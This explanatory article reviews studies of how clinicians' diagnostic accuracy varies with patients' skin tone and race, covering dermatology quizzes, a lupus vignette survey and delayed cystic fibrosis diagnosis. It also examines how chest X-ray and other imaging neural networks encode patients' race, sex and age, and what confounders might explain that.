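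In a hypothetical example, 2% of people in each of two groups have glaucoma, so P(Y|A) is the same for both. A large cup appears in 60% of glaucoma patients in either group, but in 5% of healthy people in the small-disc group and 20% in the large-disc group. Given a large cup, the probability of glaucoma is then about 20% in the small-disc group and 6% in the large-disc group. Group membership is therefore informative about glaucoma only once the cup size is known.

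However, an eye doctor can measure the disc, and disc size varies so widely within every race that the measurement predicts cup size much better than race does. Race would still carry some information after that, since Black Americans get the most common form of glaucoma several times as often as White Americans. How much it adds depends on what else the doctor knows, such as the patient's eye pressure and age, and whether a parent or sibling has the disease.

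## How clinicians use skin tone and race in diagnosis

Clinicians use skin tone in two ways. They judge the colour and shape of a rash or mole against the skin around it, so a doctor who learned what a disease looks like on light skin may not recognise it on dark skin. They also treat skin tone, or the race they infer from it, as a hint about which diseases a patient is likely to have. A photograph of a rash can prompt both, so some of the evidence is hard to interpret.

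### Accuracy on light and darker skin

Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched 3,724 articles and found 16 studies that compared the diagnostic accuracy of doctors or medical students on light and darker skin. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in 3 and not significantly different in 2. Because the studies varied so much in method and quality, Ding and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, the bottom grade on the scale medical reviewers usually use.

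This tally gives small studies the same weight as large ones and omits the size of the gap. Thirteen of the 16 studies were quizzes, and only three looked at misdiagnosis among real patients. Two of those found more misdiagnosis in darker-skinned patients, and the third, on a form of patchy hair loss, found no racial difference. All 16 studies come from North America or Europe, and none from a place where most patients have dark skin, so they can't show whether disease is harder to recognise on dark skin for all doctors or only for those who rarely see it there.

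Fenton, Elliott and colleagues (2020) quizzed students at two American medical schools. The quiz had ten multiple-choice questions, each with a photograph and a brief description, according to a summary in Plastic Surgery Practice. The students made more mistakes on darker skin (Fitzpatrick types IV–VI) than on lighter skin (types I–III), particularly with squamous cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), eczema and hives.

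Specialists are also less accurate on darker skin. Krefting, Moelleken and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of visual diagnostic accuracy of dermatologists practicing in Germany*, showed 129 dermatologists 24 photographs of 12 diseases, each disease once on light skin and once on darker skin. With no other information about the patients, the doctors were right 72.1% of the time on light skin and 52.8% on darker skin.

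| Disease | Correct on light skin | Correct on darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 88.8% | 30.3% |
| Acne | 96.8% | 46.7% |
| Ringworm of the body | 60.0% | 11.5% |
| Herpes simplex | 70.9% | 37.9% |
| Dark band on a nail | 96.7% | 75.5% |
| Eczema | 92.3% | 71.4% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis | 61.6% | 41.9% |
| Shingles | 97.9% | 86.3% |
| Folliculitis decalvans (scarring of the scalp) | 29.7% | 24.5% |
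| Kaposi sarcoma | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Acne keloidalis (scarring bumps on the nape) | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Ringworm of the scalp | 73.3% | 91.8% |

Most of the large gaps are in inflammatory diseases, where doctors look for redness that is faint or absent on dark skin. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction that makes the skin peel away, can kill within days, but fewer than half of the dermatologists recognised it on darker skin. The gap was no narrower among more experienced doctors. Board-certified dermatologists scored 76.4% on light skin and 55.0% on darker skin, which is lower than the 64.0% trainees scored on light skin.

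The main weakness of the German quiz is that it had only one photograph for each combination of disease and skin tone. If the photograph of psoriasis on darker skin happened to be a hard one, recruiting more doctors would not have corrected for that. Treating the 12 pairs of photographs as the sample gives an average gap of about 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 to 35. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Only about 3% of the invited doctors took part, and if they were unusually interested in the subject, other German dermatologists may do worse.

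Two larger studies found much smaller gaps. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), physicians working without AI help were about four percentage points less accurate on skin types V–VI than on lighter skin. *Does clinical exposure to different skin tones during training improve diagnostic ability?* (Shammoon, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) tested 411 students and doctors on 11 conditions, each shown on white and non-white skin. They made about one extra error on non-white skin for every 25 pairs of patients, compared with about one for every five pairs in the German study.

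The written case that Shammoon and colleagues put beside each photograph probably explains part of the contrast. A student can often diagnose meningitis from a fever, a headache and sensitivity to light without recognising the rash. Real consultations also include a history, so the German result probably overstates the gap in ordinary practice, at least for diseases with distinctive symptoms.

### Diseases that doctors recognise better on darker skin

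Ding and colleagues name several exceptions to the general pattern, and these seem to have different causes. One is tinea versicolor, a yeast infection that leaves patches lighter or darker than the surrounding skin. The pale patches stand out on dark skin, so the disease is easier to see. Similarly, in *Evaluation of dermatologic diagnostic ability on skin of colour*, Greene, Ghalambor and colleagues (2024) found that medical students in Arizona scored about the same overall on white skin (61.7%) and darker skin (66.2%). But the students did better on white skin when the main sign was redness, and on darker skin when it was a change in pigment.

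This exception didn't hold in the quiz by Shammoon and colleagues, where participants who mostly saw white patients recognised tinea versicolor more often on white skin (42.2% against 33.2%) and the others did about equally well on both. Results for hives also differed between quizzes. Fenton's students recognised hives less often on darker skin, while both groups of Shammoon's participants did somewhat better on darker skin (82.4% against 74.3% for those who mostly saw white patients, and 72.3% against 63.8% for the others). The choice of photographs is a likely reason why the direction of a gap changes from one quiz to another.

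Ringworm of the scalp is an exception for another reason. It is more common in Black children, at least in the United States, and Ding and colleagues suggest that doctors recognise it better on dark skin because they are more familiar with it there. But dark-skinned patients made up a median of only 5.2% of the German dermatologists' practice, so few of these dermatologists can have seen many such cases. They may instead have learned that scalp ringworm is typical of Black patients and used skin tone as a hint. The quiz counted only correct answers, so it can't show how often this hint leads to wrong diagnoses. A doctor who diagnoses ringworm in every Black patient with a scaly scalp would get the ringworm photograph right but would misdiagnose Black patients with psoriasis.

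The result for dark bands on the nails goes against the familiarity explanation. Harmless bands are much more common in dark-skinned people, yet the German dermatologists identified them less often on darker skin (75.5%, against 96.7% on lighter skin). With only one pair of photographs, the particular pictures might explain this result, as they might the one for scalp ringworm.

The exception for lupus, an autoimmune disease that can attack the joints, skin and kidneys, comes from a survey in which doctors read a written case with no photograph and no rash, so it doesn't reflect how the disease looks. (A table in the review mistakenly describes accuracy for lupus as poorer in darker-skinned patients, but the review's text and the survey's figures both show the reverse.) Ahmad, Ghanem and colleagues (2024), in *Skin colour and disease diagnosis*, report that 73.5% of students in Kuwait recognised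 the facial rash of lupus in a photograph of light skin and 55.0% in one of darker skin, although they warn that the second photograph barely showed the rash.

### Textbooks, patients and teaching

Most researchers in this field blame the gap on training, and the images students learn from mostly show light skin. Krefting and colleagues cite a 2021 count that found people of colour in 4 to 19% of the images in common American dermatology textbooks. One standard German textbook had about 4%, and another had 0.54%. Forsyth and colleagues cite a higher figure, 20.1%, for skin types IV–VI.

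Dark skin can be even rarer in images of a single disease. *Skin Tone Representation of Early Lyme Disease in Medical Education Resources* found 47 images of early Lyme disease in 16 teaching resources, 44 of them on light skin. The typical textbook had none on dark skin.

Images of dark skin are also scarce outside dermatology. Nagata, Ohde and Kottner (2026), in *Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks*, sorted 475 images by Monk shade and found none in the three darkest shades. *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* found dark skin in 4.84% of the figures it examined. *Analysis of the representation of skin tone diversity amongst medical resources* found no significant change from 2009 to 2022 in the average skin tone of textbook images showing the skin signs of rheumatic diseases.

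Students need at least a few examples of each disease on dark skin, however rare such patients are, so matching the population is a poor standard for choosing a textbook's images. Krefting and colleagues put the number of people of African descent in Germany at more than a million, a little over 1% of the population, so a German textbook with 4% of its images on dark skin is not obviously out of line with the country's patients. But if that book has 500 images, only 20 are on dark skin, to cover all of its diseases.

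The few images of dark skin are also spread unevenly across diseases. *The impact of patient skin colour on diagnostic ability and confidence* (Dodd, Rafi et al., 2023) cites an American study in which dermatology textbooks had plenty of images of syphilis on dark skin but few of acne or dermatitis. Students using such books could learn to associate dark skin with sexually transmitted infection without learning what acne looks like on it.

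Dodd and colleagues also asked eight British students to think aloud while looking at 12 conditions on white and non-white skin. With non-white skin, the students made fewer remarks that suggested quick recognition (62, against 81 with white skin) and more that expressed uncertainty (151 against 118), but did about as much step-by-step reasoning. In a separate quiz of 185 students, accuracy was lower on non-white skin for 5 of the 12 conditions, including shingles and the rash of meningococcal disease. These results fit the idea that students lack a mental picture of the disease on dark skin, though eight students are too few to settle it.

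Shammoon and colleagues compared 187 participants who mostly saw white patients with 224 who mostly saw non-white patients. Both groups did worse on non-white skin, by almost the same amount (0.40 and 0.46 extra errors over the 11 conditions). This suggests that seeing too few dark-skinned patients is not the main reason students do worse on dark skin.

That result is weaker evidence against familiarity as an explanation than it seems. Only 41 of the 224 said that most of their patients were Black, and the rest had mostly seen Asian, mixed or other patients, who may have had fairly light skin. The groups also differed in training, since many of the 224 were qualified doctors from abroad and nearly all of the 187 were British students. Doctors who trained in countries with few white patients may still have learned from books that show mainly white skin, which would produce the same gap.

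Kuwait offers a more direct look at what training does. Ahmad and colleagues gave 653 students, from the second to the seventh year of medical school, the same six conditions on light and darker skin. The figures are the share of students who chose the right diagnosis:

| Condition | Light skin, year 2 | Light skin, year 7 | Darker skin, year 2 | Darker skin, year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyme disease rash | 48.1% | 89.6% | 22.8% | 16.9% |
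| Basal cell carcinoma | 35.2% | 83.1% | 21.6% | 35.1% |
| Chickenpox | 65.4% | 84.4% | 46.3% | 42.9% |
| Eczema | 36.4% | 64.9% | 48.8% | 36.4% |
| Lupus rash | 39.5% | 84.4% | 28.4% | 64.9% |
| Psoriasis | 39.5% | 87.0% | 45.7% | 87.0% |

Final-year students were far better than second-year students on light skin, but on darker skin they were no better at recognising Lyme disease, chickenpox or eczema, so the gap between skin tones for these conditions was wider in the final year. The study compared different students in each year, so differences between classes could explain some of the change. Final-year students recognised psoriasis equally well on both skin tones, which a general difficulty with dark skin wouldn't explain. Training seems to improve diagnosis on darker skin for some diseases but not others, perhaps depending on which images the students had seen.

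Teaching can close the gap in the short term. In *Testing undergraduate medical students' ability to correctly identify skin conditions*, Abeck, Heinen and colleagues (2026) tested students in Hamburg at the start and end of a seminar on darker skin. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 54.8% to 92.5%. So the diseases are probably visible on dark skin, but the second test mostly measured what students remembered from an hour or two earlier.

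Lee, Thandi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Medical Students/Medical Practitioners to Diagnose Dermatologic Conditions in Skin of Color*, found only eight studies of such training, with 667 participants in all. Krefting and colleagues recommend special courses partly because dermatologists who had taken one did better on darker skin (55.7% against 51.9%). But only seven doctors had taken a course, and chance could easily explain the small difference.

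### Race as a hint: the lupus survey

Doctors can make mistakes with dark-skinned patients even when they read the skin correctly. Shammoon and colleagues cite an American survey of dermatology residents in which the odds of choosing to biopsy a cancerous lesion were 58% lower on darker skin. Some residents may not have recognised the cancer, while others may have seen the warning signs but thought cancer unlikely because of the patient's skin tone. Studies using photographs can't distinguish these explanations, but studies using written cases can, because every participant reads the same symptoms.

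For *Effect of race and sex on lupus diagnosis in primary care*, Howren, Tran and colleagues (2026) sent such a case to American primary care doctors, and 1,031 completed it. The patient had a history of fever, joint pain, fatigue and sensitivity to sunlight, but no rash. Each doctor received a randomly chosen version in which the patient was a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man, with everything else identical. The doctors listed their top three diagnoses, then saw laboratory results and chose one. The last column below gives new lupus cases per 100,000 people a year in San Francisco, which the survey cites for comparison.

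| Patient in the case | Lupus among top three | Lupus ranked first | Lupus incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 72.2% | 31.6% | 30.5 |
| White woman | 68.0% | 22.5% | 5.3 |
| Black man | 60.1% | 21.7% | 2.1 |
| White man | 55.3% | 10.7% | 0.6 |

The order of the four patients is the same in every column. With the groups combined, sex made more difference than race to whether doctors listed lupus at all. They listed it for 70% of the women and 58% of the men, and for 66% of the Black patients and 62% of the White patients, a racial gap that could be due to chance. Race made more difference to whether they ranked lupus first, which they did for 27% of the Black patients and 17% of the White patients, about the same gap as between women and men.

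Howren and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have relied on a mental shortcut, judging how closely the patient resembled a typical case of lupus. They may be right, but a doctor who used base rates correctly would also rank lupus higher for a Black woman. If the symptoms were equally informative in all four patients, they would not change the ratios between the patients' odds of lupus. In San Francisco, lupus is about 50 times as common in Black women as in White men. The ratio among patients who already have these symptoms could be quite different, because other causes of joint pain also vary by race and sex, but it is probably still large, and the doctors' lists differed much less than that.

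The survey can't show whether the doctors gave race and sex too much weight, because the correct diagnosis was always lupus. It measured sensitivity but not false positives, so a doctor who diagnosed lupus in every Black woman with sore joints would have scored perfectly on that version of the case. To find out whether knowing a patient's race and sex helps or harms diagnosis overall, researchers would also need cases in which a Black woman has similar symptoms but a different disease.

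The doctors also listed a sexually transmitted infection for 15.8% of the Black men, 11.8% of the White men, 8.8% of the Black women and 5.1% of the White women. Gonorrhoea can cause fever and joint pain, and its reported rate is higher among Black Americans, so some doctors may have been following the statistics. Others may have been following a stereotype about Black people's sex lives, and here too it is impossible to tell the two apart from the lists alone.

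Doctors listed sarcoidosis 21 times, 19 of them for Black patients. That ratio is far larger than the two- or threefold difference in how common the disease is, but it need not be an error. When doctors can list only three diseases, a modest difference in probability can decide whether a disease is included, and 21 mentions is a small number.

The laboratory results should have helped with the diagnosis, since they included a positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which almost all lupus patients have. But the share of doctors who diagnosed lupus was 63.9% both before and after they saw the results. The gap between the Black woman and the White man narrowed from 17 points to 10, and 40% of the doctors still missed lupus in the men. Men with lupus tend to have more severe disease by the time they are diagnosed. Howren and colleagues suggest that doctors' reluctance to consider lupus in men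 may contribute, although the disease may also be more aggressive in men.

### Cystic fibrosis

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus and causes repeated infections. Many doctors learned to think of it as a disease of white people. In *The Misuse of Race in Medical Diagnosis*, Garcia (2004) describes a Black childhood friend, Lela, whose doctors for years recorded her as a Black child with a fever and cough or with another pneumonia. When she was eight, a radiologist who had never met her noticed her chest X-ray and recognized cystic fibrosis.

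Garcia, a paediatrician, was Lela's friend, not her doctor, and tells the story from memory, without medical records. The essay first appeared in a newspaper for academics in 2003. Garcia writes only that the radiologist had never seen Lela face to face, which does not establish that the radiologist got the diagnosis right because race was hidden. The request for the X-ray may have mentioned her race. The radiologist may also have done better because the case was new to them, or because they had seen more cases of cystic fibrosis than her other doctors. Garcia thinks Lela would "probably" have had the right diagnosis much earlier if she had been white.

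Individual cases also make that judgement plausible. *Phenotypic Presentations of Cystic Fibrosis in Children of African Descent* describes a child with typical symptoms whose doctors took more than a year to diagnose the disease because of the child's ethnic origin. ABC7 reports on Terry Wright, a Black American who learned of the disease only at 51. These cases can't show how often such delays happen.

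Cystic fibrosis is usually estimated to affect about one in 3,000 White babies in the United States and one in 15,000 Black babies. *Evaluating precision medicine tools in cystic fibrosis for racial and ethnic fairness* analysed an American registry of 26,392 patients, of whom 92.8% were White and 4.4% were Black. However, some of the difference comes from who gets tested. *Reflections on 50 Years of Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening Experience* reports that about 7% of the 6,354 American children identified through newborn screening between 2010 and 2018 were African American. The two groups cover different ages and years, so they aren't strictly comparable, but screening every baby should find patients whom doctors would otherwise have overlooked.

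The old assumption can affect even screening. In the study of children of African descent, screening missed 25% of those with cystic fibrosis, compared with an expected figure below 5% in the general population. The screening looked for 29 mutations, and 7 of the 16 children had none of them. *The burden of cystic fibrosis in North Africa* reports that doctors in many African hospitals seldom consider the disease or run the sweat test that would detect it. The recorded rate then stays low, which gives doctors a reason not to test.

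Suppose, though, that the fivefold difference is entirely real, and that 10% of White children with Lela's history of repeated pneumonia have cystic fibrosis (an invented figure). If the history is equally informative in Black children, then by Bayes' rule about 2% of those with the same history have the disease. The sweat test is cheap and painless, and early treatment protects the lungs, so a 2% risk easily justifies testing. A doctor who used the base rate properly would therefore have tested Lela, not ruled the disease out because of her race as if a lower probability were zero.

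Howren's doctors shifted their rankings in the direction that disease rates justify, but the survey can't show whether they went too far, from a reasonable use of base rates into stereotyping. A doctor who ignores typical symptoms of cystic fibrosis for a year because the patient is Black has clearly gone too far, since no realistic difference in rates would justify it. Using race to add a disease to the list usually leads only to an extra test, but using it to rule one out can leave a child untreated for years.

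No base rate supports the guess in Garcia's second example. An emergency doctor referred a 14-year-old Black boy with a headache and a positive drug test, adding that he was probably in a gang. Garcia ordered a brain scan and found a large cyst blocking the flow of fluid around the brain. Gang membership doesn't cause headaches, so the guess wouldn't have helped Garcia diagnose the boy even if it had been right.

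Garcia also points out that doctors usually guess a patient's race by looking, and gives the example of a colleague who described a Nigerian father as African American. Such a guess is a rough guide to ancestry, which is what matters for an inherited disease like cystic fibrosis. Family history or a genetic test is more informative.

### What image readers know about the patient

Radiologists can't see a patient's race in a chest X-ray, so it can influence their reading only if someone tells them. An experiment could test whether it does by giving the patient's race to some readers and not others. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* reviews many similar experiments with other kinds of information. In one from 1988, six readers interpreted 44 chest X-rays twice, once knowing only the patient's age and sex and once with a tentative diagnosis as well. The tentative diagnosis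 helped them find complex abnormalities but not simple nodules. In another, from 1990, five readers did no better on 247 X-rays with the clinical history than without it, and they took about 6.5 seconds longer on each X-ray with the history.

In several of these experiments, readers always had the patient's age and sex, so the results can't show what those details contribute. None of these comparisons varied race. They do show that a few words beside an image can change what a trained reader finds in it, and that the effect depends on the task. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* notes that details such as age and sex help radiologists narrow the list of possible diseases but may also unconsciously bias what they look for. The dataset's developers had a radiologist read 1,083 X-rays without the reason for the examination, so that the readings would depend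 only on the images. They didn't test how much the missing information would have changed the readings.

A useful experiment on race would show readers images of patients with and without the disease, assign each image a race at random, and ask for a probability instead of a single diagnosis. Researchers could then check whether the shift in probability matched the real difference in disease rates between races, and whether it shrank when the image was decisive. Random labels couldn't show whether knowing a patient's race makes diagnoses more accurate, because they aren't linked to the disease. Testing that would require showing some readers the patients' recorded race and others no race.

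## What imaging models can detect about a patient's race, sex and age

Neural networks can predict a patient's race, sex and age from a chest X-ray. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some train a whole network to predict race, which shows how much information about race the images contain. Others check whether a network trained for another purpose, such as finding pneumonia, encodes race, meaning that its internal numbers predict race.

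### The linear probe

The usual test for encoding is a linear probe. The list of numbers that an image encoder produces for each image, its embedding, is often 500 to 800 numbers long. The researcher freezes the encoder, so that its weights can't change, and runs images through it from patients whose race is on record. A simple classifier then learns one weight for each number in the embedding. To score a new image, it multiplies each number z by its weight w and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

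$$s = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d + b$$

A high score might mean "Black" and a low score "White". The researcher then scores patients who were not in the training set and calculates the AUROC. Because the score is only a weighted sum, a high AUROC means that the embedding already contained the information in an easily usable form.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, probed six frozen encoders on 230,697 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The AUROC was 0.942 for sex. For telling Black from White patients, it averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across encoders. The probe explained about 56% of the variation in age. Ages in this collection have a standard deviation of 19.5 years, so the probe's estimates would typically be off by about 13 years.

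A model with an AUROC of 0.83 can still get many patients' race wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are Black and the rest White, and that the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that correctly labels 150 of the Black patients would also label 200 White patients as Black, so most of the patients labeled Black would be White.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, probed three encoders on the CheXpert chest X-ray dataset and found that sex was the easiest attribute to predict. AUROC was 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age group and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. The highest figures came from the RAD-DINO encoder, whose pretraining images included CheXpert, so it might do less well on X-rays from elsewhere.

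Encoders differ considerably in how much demographic information they retain. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) used random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than linear probes to predict sex from five encoders' embeddings of the same brain scans. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for men and for women, ranged from 68% to 91%. Because the scans were identical, the gap reflects differences between the encoders.

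### Predicting race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) opened the question in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Instead of using probes, they trained whole networks to predict the race that patients had reported, limited to Asian, Black and White. AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, mostly of the chest, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. When they tested the chest X-ray and CT networks on hospitals that had supplied no training images, AUROC fell slightly for X-rays and somewhat more for CT, so the networks were not simply recognising the quirks of one hospital.

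Networks trained to predict race do much better at it than probes on disease models. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to find diseases in MIMIC-CXR images, froze it and added a race classifier, which reached an AUROC of 0.64. A network that Gichoya and colleagues trained to predict race on the same collection reached 0.97. This difference in training may also explain why an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reported an AUROC for race of only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues describe as conflicting with their results. Jabbour's group had trained a network on other X-rays and then adjusted only its final layers, which is close to a probe.

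Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether networks were predicting race from characteristics such as weight or disease, which may differ on average between racial groups. They tried to predict race from such characteristics without the image, and they also removed possible cues from the images or the training data.

| Basis for predicting race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
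| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels alone (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays without the brightest pixels, where bone shows | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays, after training on an equal mix of diseases | 0.75 |

Most of these results count against the explanation being tested. Body-mass index predicted race barely better than chance, and the networks' predictions depended little on visible disease. The bone test is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not check how much bone remained after they cut off the brightest pixels.

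The last row doesn't fit the others, because training on an equal mix of diseases sharply reduced the AUROC, to 0.75. Disease may matter more than it appears from the labels, since a label such as "pneumonia" leaves out its severity. Alternatively, equalising the mix may have left too few images to train a good network.

### Filters, low resolution and crops

Gichoya and colleagues also altered the images to find out which part of them contained the signal for race. Any image is a sum of gradual changes in brightness, which form broad shapes such as the outline of the chest, and rapid changes, which form edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps the gradual changes and a high-pass filter keeps the rapid ones. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images were extremely blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well when the radiologists on the team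 could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. So the signal can't lie only in broad shapes or only in fine texture.

Similarly, at reduced resolution, AUROC stayed above 0.95 for images of at least 160 by 160 pixels. It was lower for smaller images but still better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels. An image that small shows no anatomy but does show how bright the middle of the chest is compared with its edges.

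The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Blanking out any one square had little effect on how well the networks predicted race, and in most cases they did almost as well from a single square as from the whole image. So the networks can't have been relying on a cue in one spot, such as a marker that technicians place in the corner of the film. They could predict race from the lungs alone and from the image without the lungs, though less well than from the whole image. Networks trained on images from one type of machine, or from one hospital site, also did well, so they can't have depended entirely on recognising a scanner used more often for one racial group.

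A signal spread over the whole image could come from a trait of the body, such as the amount of soft tissue, or from the exposure setting, which changes the brightness everywhere. Filtering and cropping the images can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Brightness and the way the X-ray is taken

The brightness of a chest X-ray's pixels alone gives some information about the patient's race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each image to the share of pixels at each grey level. From these shares, one type of model predicted race with an AUROC of 0.77 and another with 0.69. The grey levels depend on the patient's body, but also on the technician's exposure setting and the software that adjusted the contrast.

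Gichoya and colleagues had largely set aside such technical causes. They noted that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and in CheXpert had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's 2024 study undermines that presumption. Sutariya and Petersen report that Lotter found technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, contribute a major part of the race signal.

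In a chest X-ray, the beam usually passes from back to front if the patient can stand. Patients who are too ill to stand are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, with the beam passing from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. If one racial group reaches hospital sicker, or more often through the emergency department, the direction of the beam will be linked to race.

But position can explain only part of this performance. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the groups' rates. If 70% of Black patients and 50% of White patients had their X-rays in bed (invented figures), a network that detected position perfectly and used nothing else would predict race with an AUROC of 0.60. It would need many other cues to reach 0.97.

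### Predicting race through sex and age

Heart ultrasound videos, or echocardiograms, are the clearest case of networks predicting race indirectly, through other characteristics that correlate with it. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on videos from Stanford and tested it there and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. AUROC for sex was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race it was 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A cardiologist might expect race to be harder to predict, since hearts change visibly with age and differ between the sexes, while standard heart measurements hardly differ by race.

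The researchers then trained networks to tell White patients from everyone else and varied the mix of training patients. With equal numbers of men and women in both groups, AUROC was 0.57. As they raised the share of men among the White patients and the share of women among the others, AUROC rose towards 0.84, about the same as for detecting sex. Skewing the mix by age instead raised it towards 0.85. The networks had evidently learned to detect sex or age, which predicted race in the skewed mix. The test patients were presumably mixed in the same way, because otherwise detecting sex would not have helped. Skewing the racial mix hardly changed how well networks predicted sex or age.

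Real hospital populations are much less lopsided than these. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men, so even perfect detection of sex would give an AUROC of only 0.52 for telling the two groups apart. Among the recorded illnesses, kidney disease differed the most, affecting 41% of Black patients and 25% of White patients. Perfect detection of the disease would give an AUROC of 0.58.

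All the recorded illnesses together predicted who was White with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the network trained at Cedars-Sinai did from the most informative echocardiogram view (0.59). Confounders could therefore account for most of the race signal in echocardiograms. They explain much less of the signal in chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images.

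### Medical devices and other traces of care

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that distinguish patients by race using *RadDiff*, a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. They first trained a network to sort chest X-rays by whether the patient was White, Asian or Black, which it did with about 75% accuracy, and selected the White and Asian patients it classified with the most confidence. In RadDiff, one model writes captions for the X-rays, a language model proposes differences from small samples, and another model scores how well each difference holds across the full sets.

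The White patients' X-rays more often showed medical devices, such as implanted chemotherapy ports. For the Asian patients, seven of the top ten differences were normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A list of differences doesn't show which ones the network used. Testing that would require hiding the devices and checking whether the predictions changed. The system can also report only differences it can describe in words, so it would miss a faint pattern in the grey levels. Devices may also reflect illness more than hospital practice, for instance if the White patients were older or more of them had cancer.

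The high AUROC on X-rays with no disease finding could still depend on medical devices, because an X-ray that shows a port or a pacemaker can have that label. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, excluded X-rays that showed devices as well as those that showed disease. They used only patients under 65, because Americans above that age usually have public insurance. Their best networks distinguished public from private insurance with an AUROC of 0.67 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. Predictions from age, race and sex together reached at most 0.59, and the networks did about as well among White patients alone.

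Insurance status isn't visible on an X-ray, so the networks must detect something associated with it, such as the hospital department, the equipment or the effects of poverty on the body. Black Americans are more likely than White Americans to have public insurance, so the same cues probably help to predict race. But the signal is weak, and race is much easier to predict than insurance.

Differences in equipment don't explain every case. In *An Investigation Into Race Bias in Random Forest Models*, Huti, Lee and colleagues (2023) predicted whether breast cancer patients were Black or White from standard measurements of their MRI scans, with 61 to 63% accuracy against 50% by chance. The make of scanner hardly differed between the two groups, but 39% of Black patients and 22% of White patients had tumours without oestrogen receptors. Tumour type isn't an obvious explanation either, because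 measurements of the whole breast predicted race as accurately as measurements of the tumour.

### What remains unexplained

Nobody has yet accounted for the strength of the race signal in chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues found no single covariate that explained it, though they said a combination might explain part of it. If ten independent cues each had an AUROC of 0.60 and normally distributed scores, the best combination of them would reach 0.79. Reaching 0.97 would take about 55 such cues, and more if the cues overlapped, as real ones do. So the networks either combine many small differences or use a few strong ones that no one has identified.

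An image probably contains more information about a patient than the recorded characteristics do. A hospital record may list only heart failure, while the X-ray shows how enlarged the heart is and how much fluid is in the lungs. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* says the explanation is unknown and suggests that disease severity and general health may play a part.

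Average differences in anatomy may also contribute. In the United States, recorded race correlates closely enough with ancestry that a network could pick up differences in bone or body proportions. A cleaner test would use X-rays taken on one machine with fixed settings, from patients of similar age, weight and health. If networks still predicted race from those images, differences in how the X-rays were taken could not explain it, but the test would not separate ancestry from the effects of living conditions.

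Models that detect race at more than one hospital could still be relying on effects of unequal care, because the chest X-rays came from Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, and American hospitals may share the same unequal patterns of care. The networks were trained to predict a label that American patients chose for themselves, so a high AUROC doesn't make race a biological category.

### What a successful probe shows

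A successful probe shows that an attribute, or something closely linked to it in the probe's training data, is available in the embedding, but not that the developers' training put it there. Askari and Golnari included an encoder called DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays, and a probe on its embeddings still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.76. A race probe that succeeds on a pneumonia model may therefore be detecting general image features that the model had before it was trained on pneumonia cases. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday images.

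The diagnosis also does not have to depend on an encoded attribute such as race, because the part of the network that produces the diagnosis has its own weights, which may give almost no importance to the numbers that reveal race. Kim and colleagues therefore treat encoding as an upper limit on how much an attribute can contribute to a diagnosis. Measuring the actual contribution takes a different test.

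A linear probe can fail to detect information that is present in the embeddings, because a weighted sum can miss patterns that a more flexible classifier finds. When Kim and colleagues removed everything about sex and race that a linear method could find in the embeddings, a small neural network still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, both higher than the linear probes had reached before the removal.

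Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, found the same for age in retinal photographs and chest X-rays. After a similar removal of age information, linear probes predicted age no better than chance, but a small neural network still predicted it with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.80.

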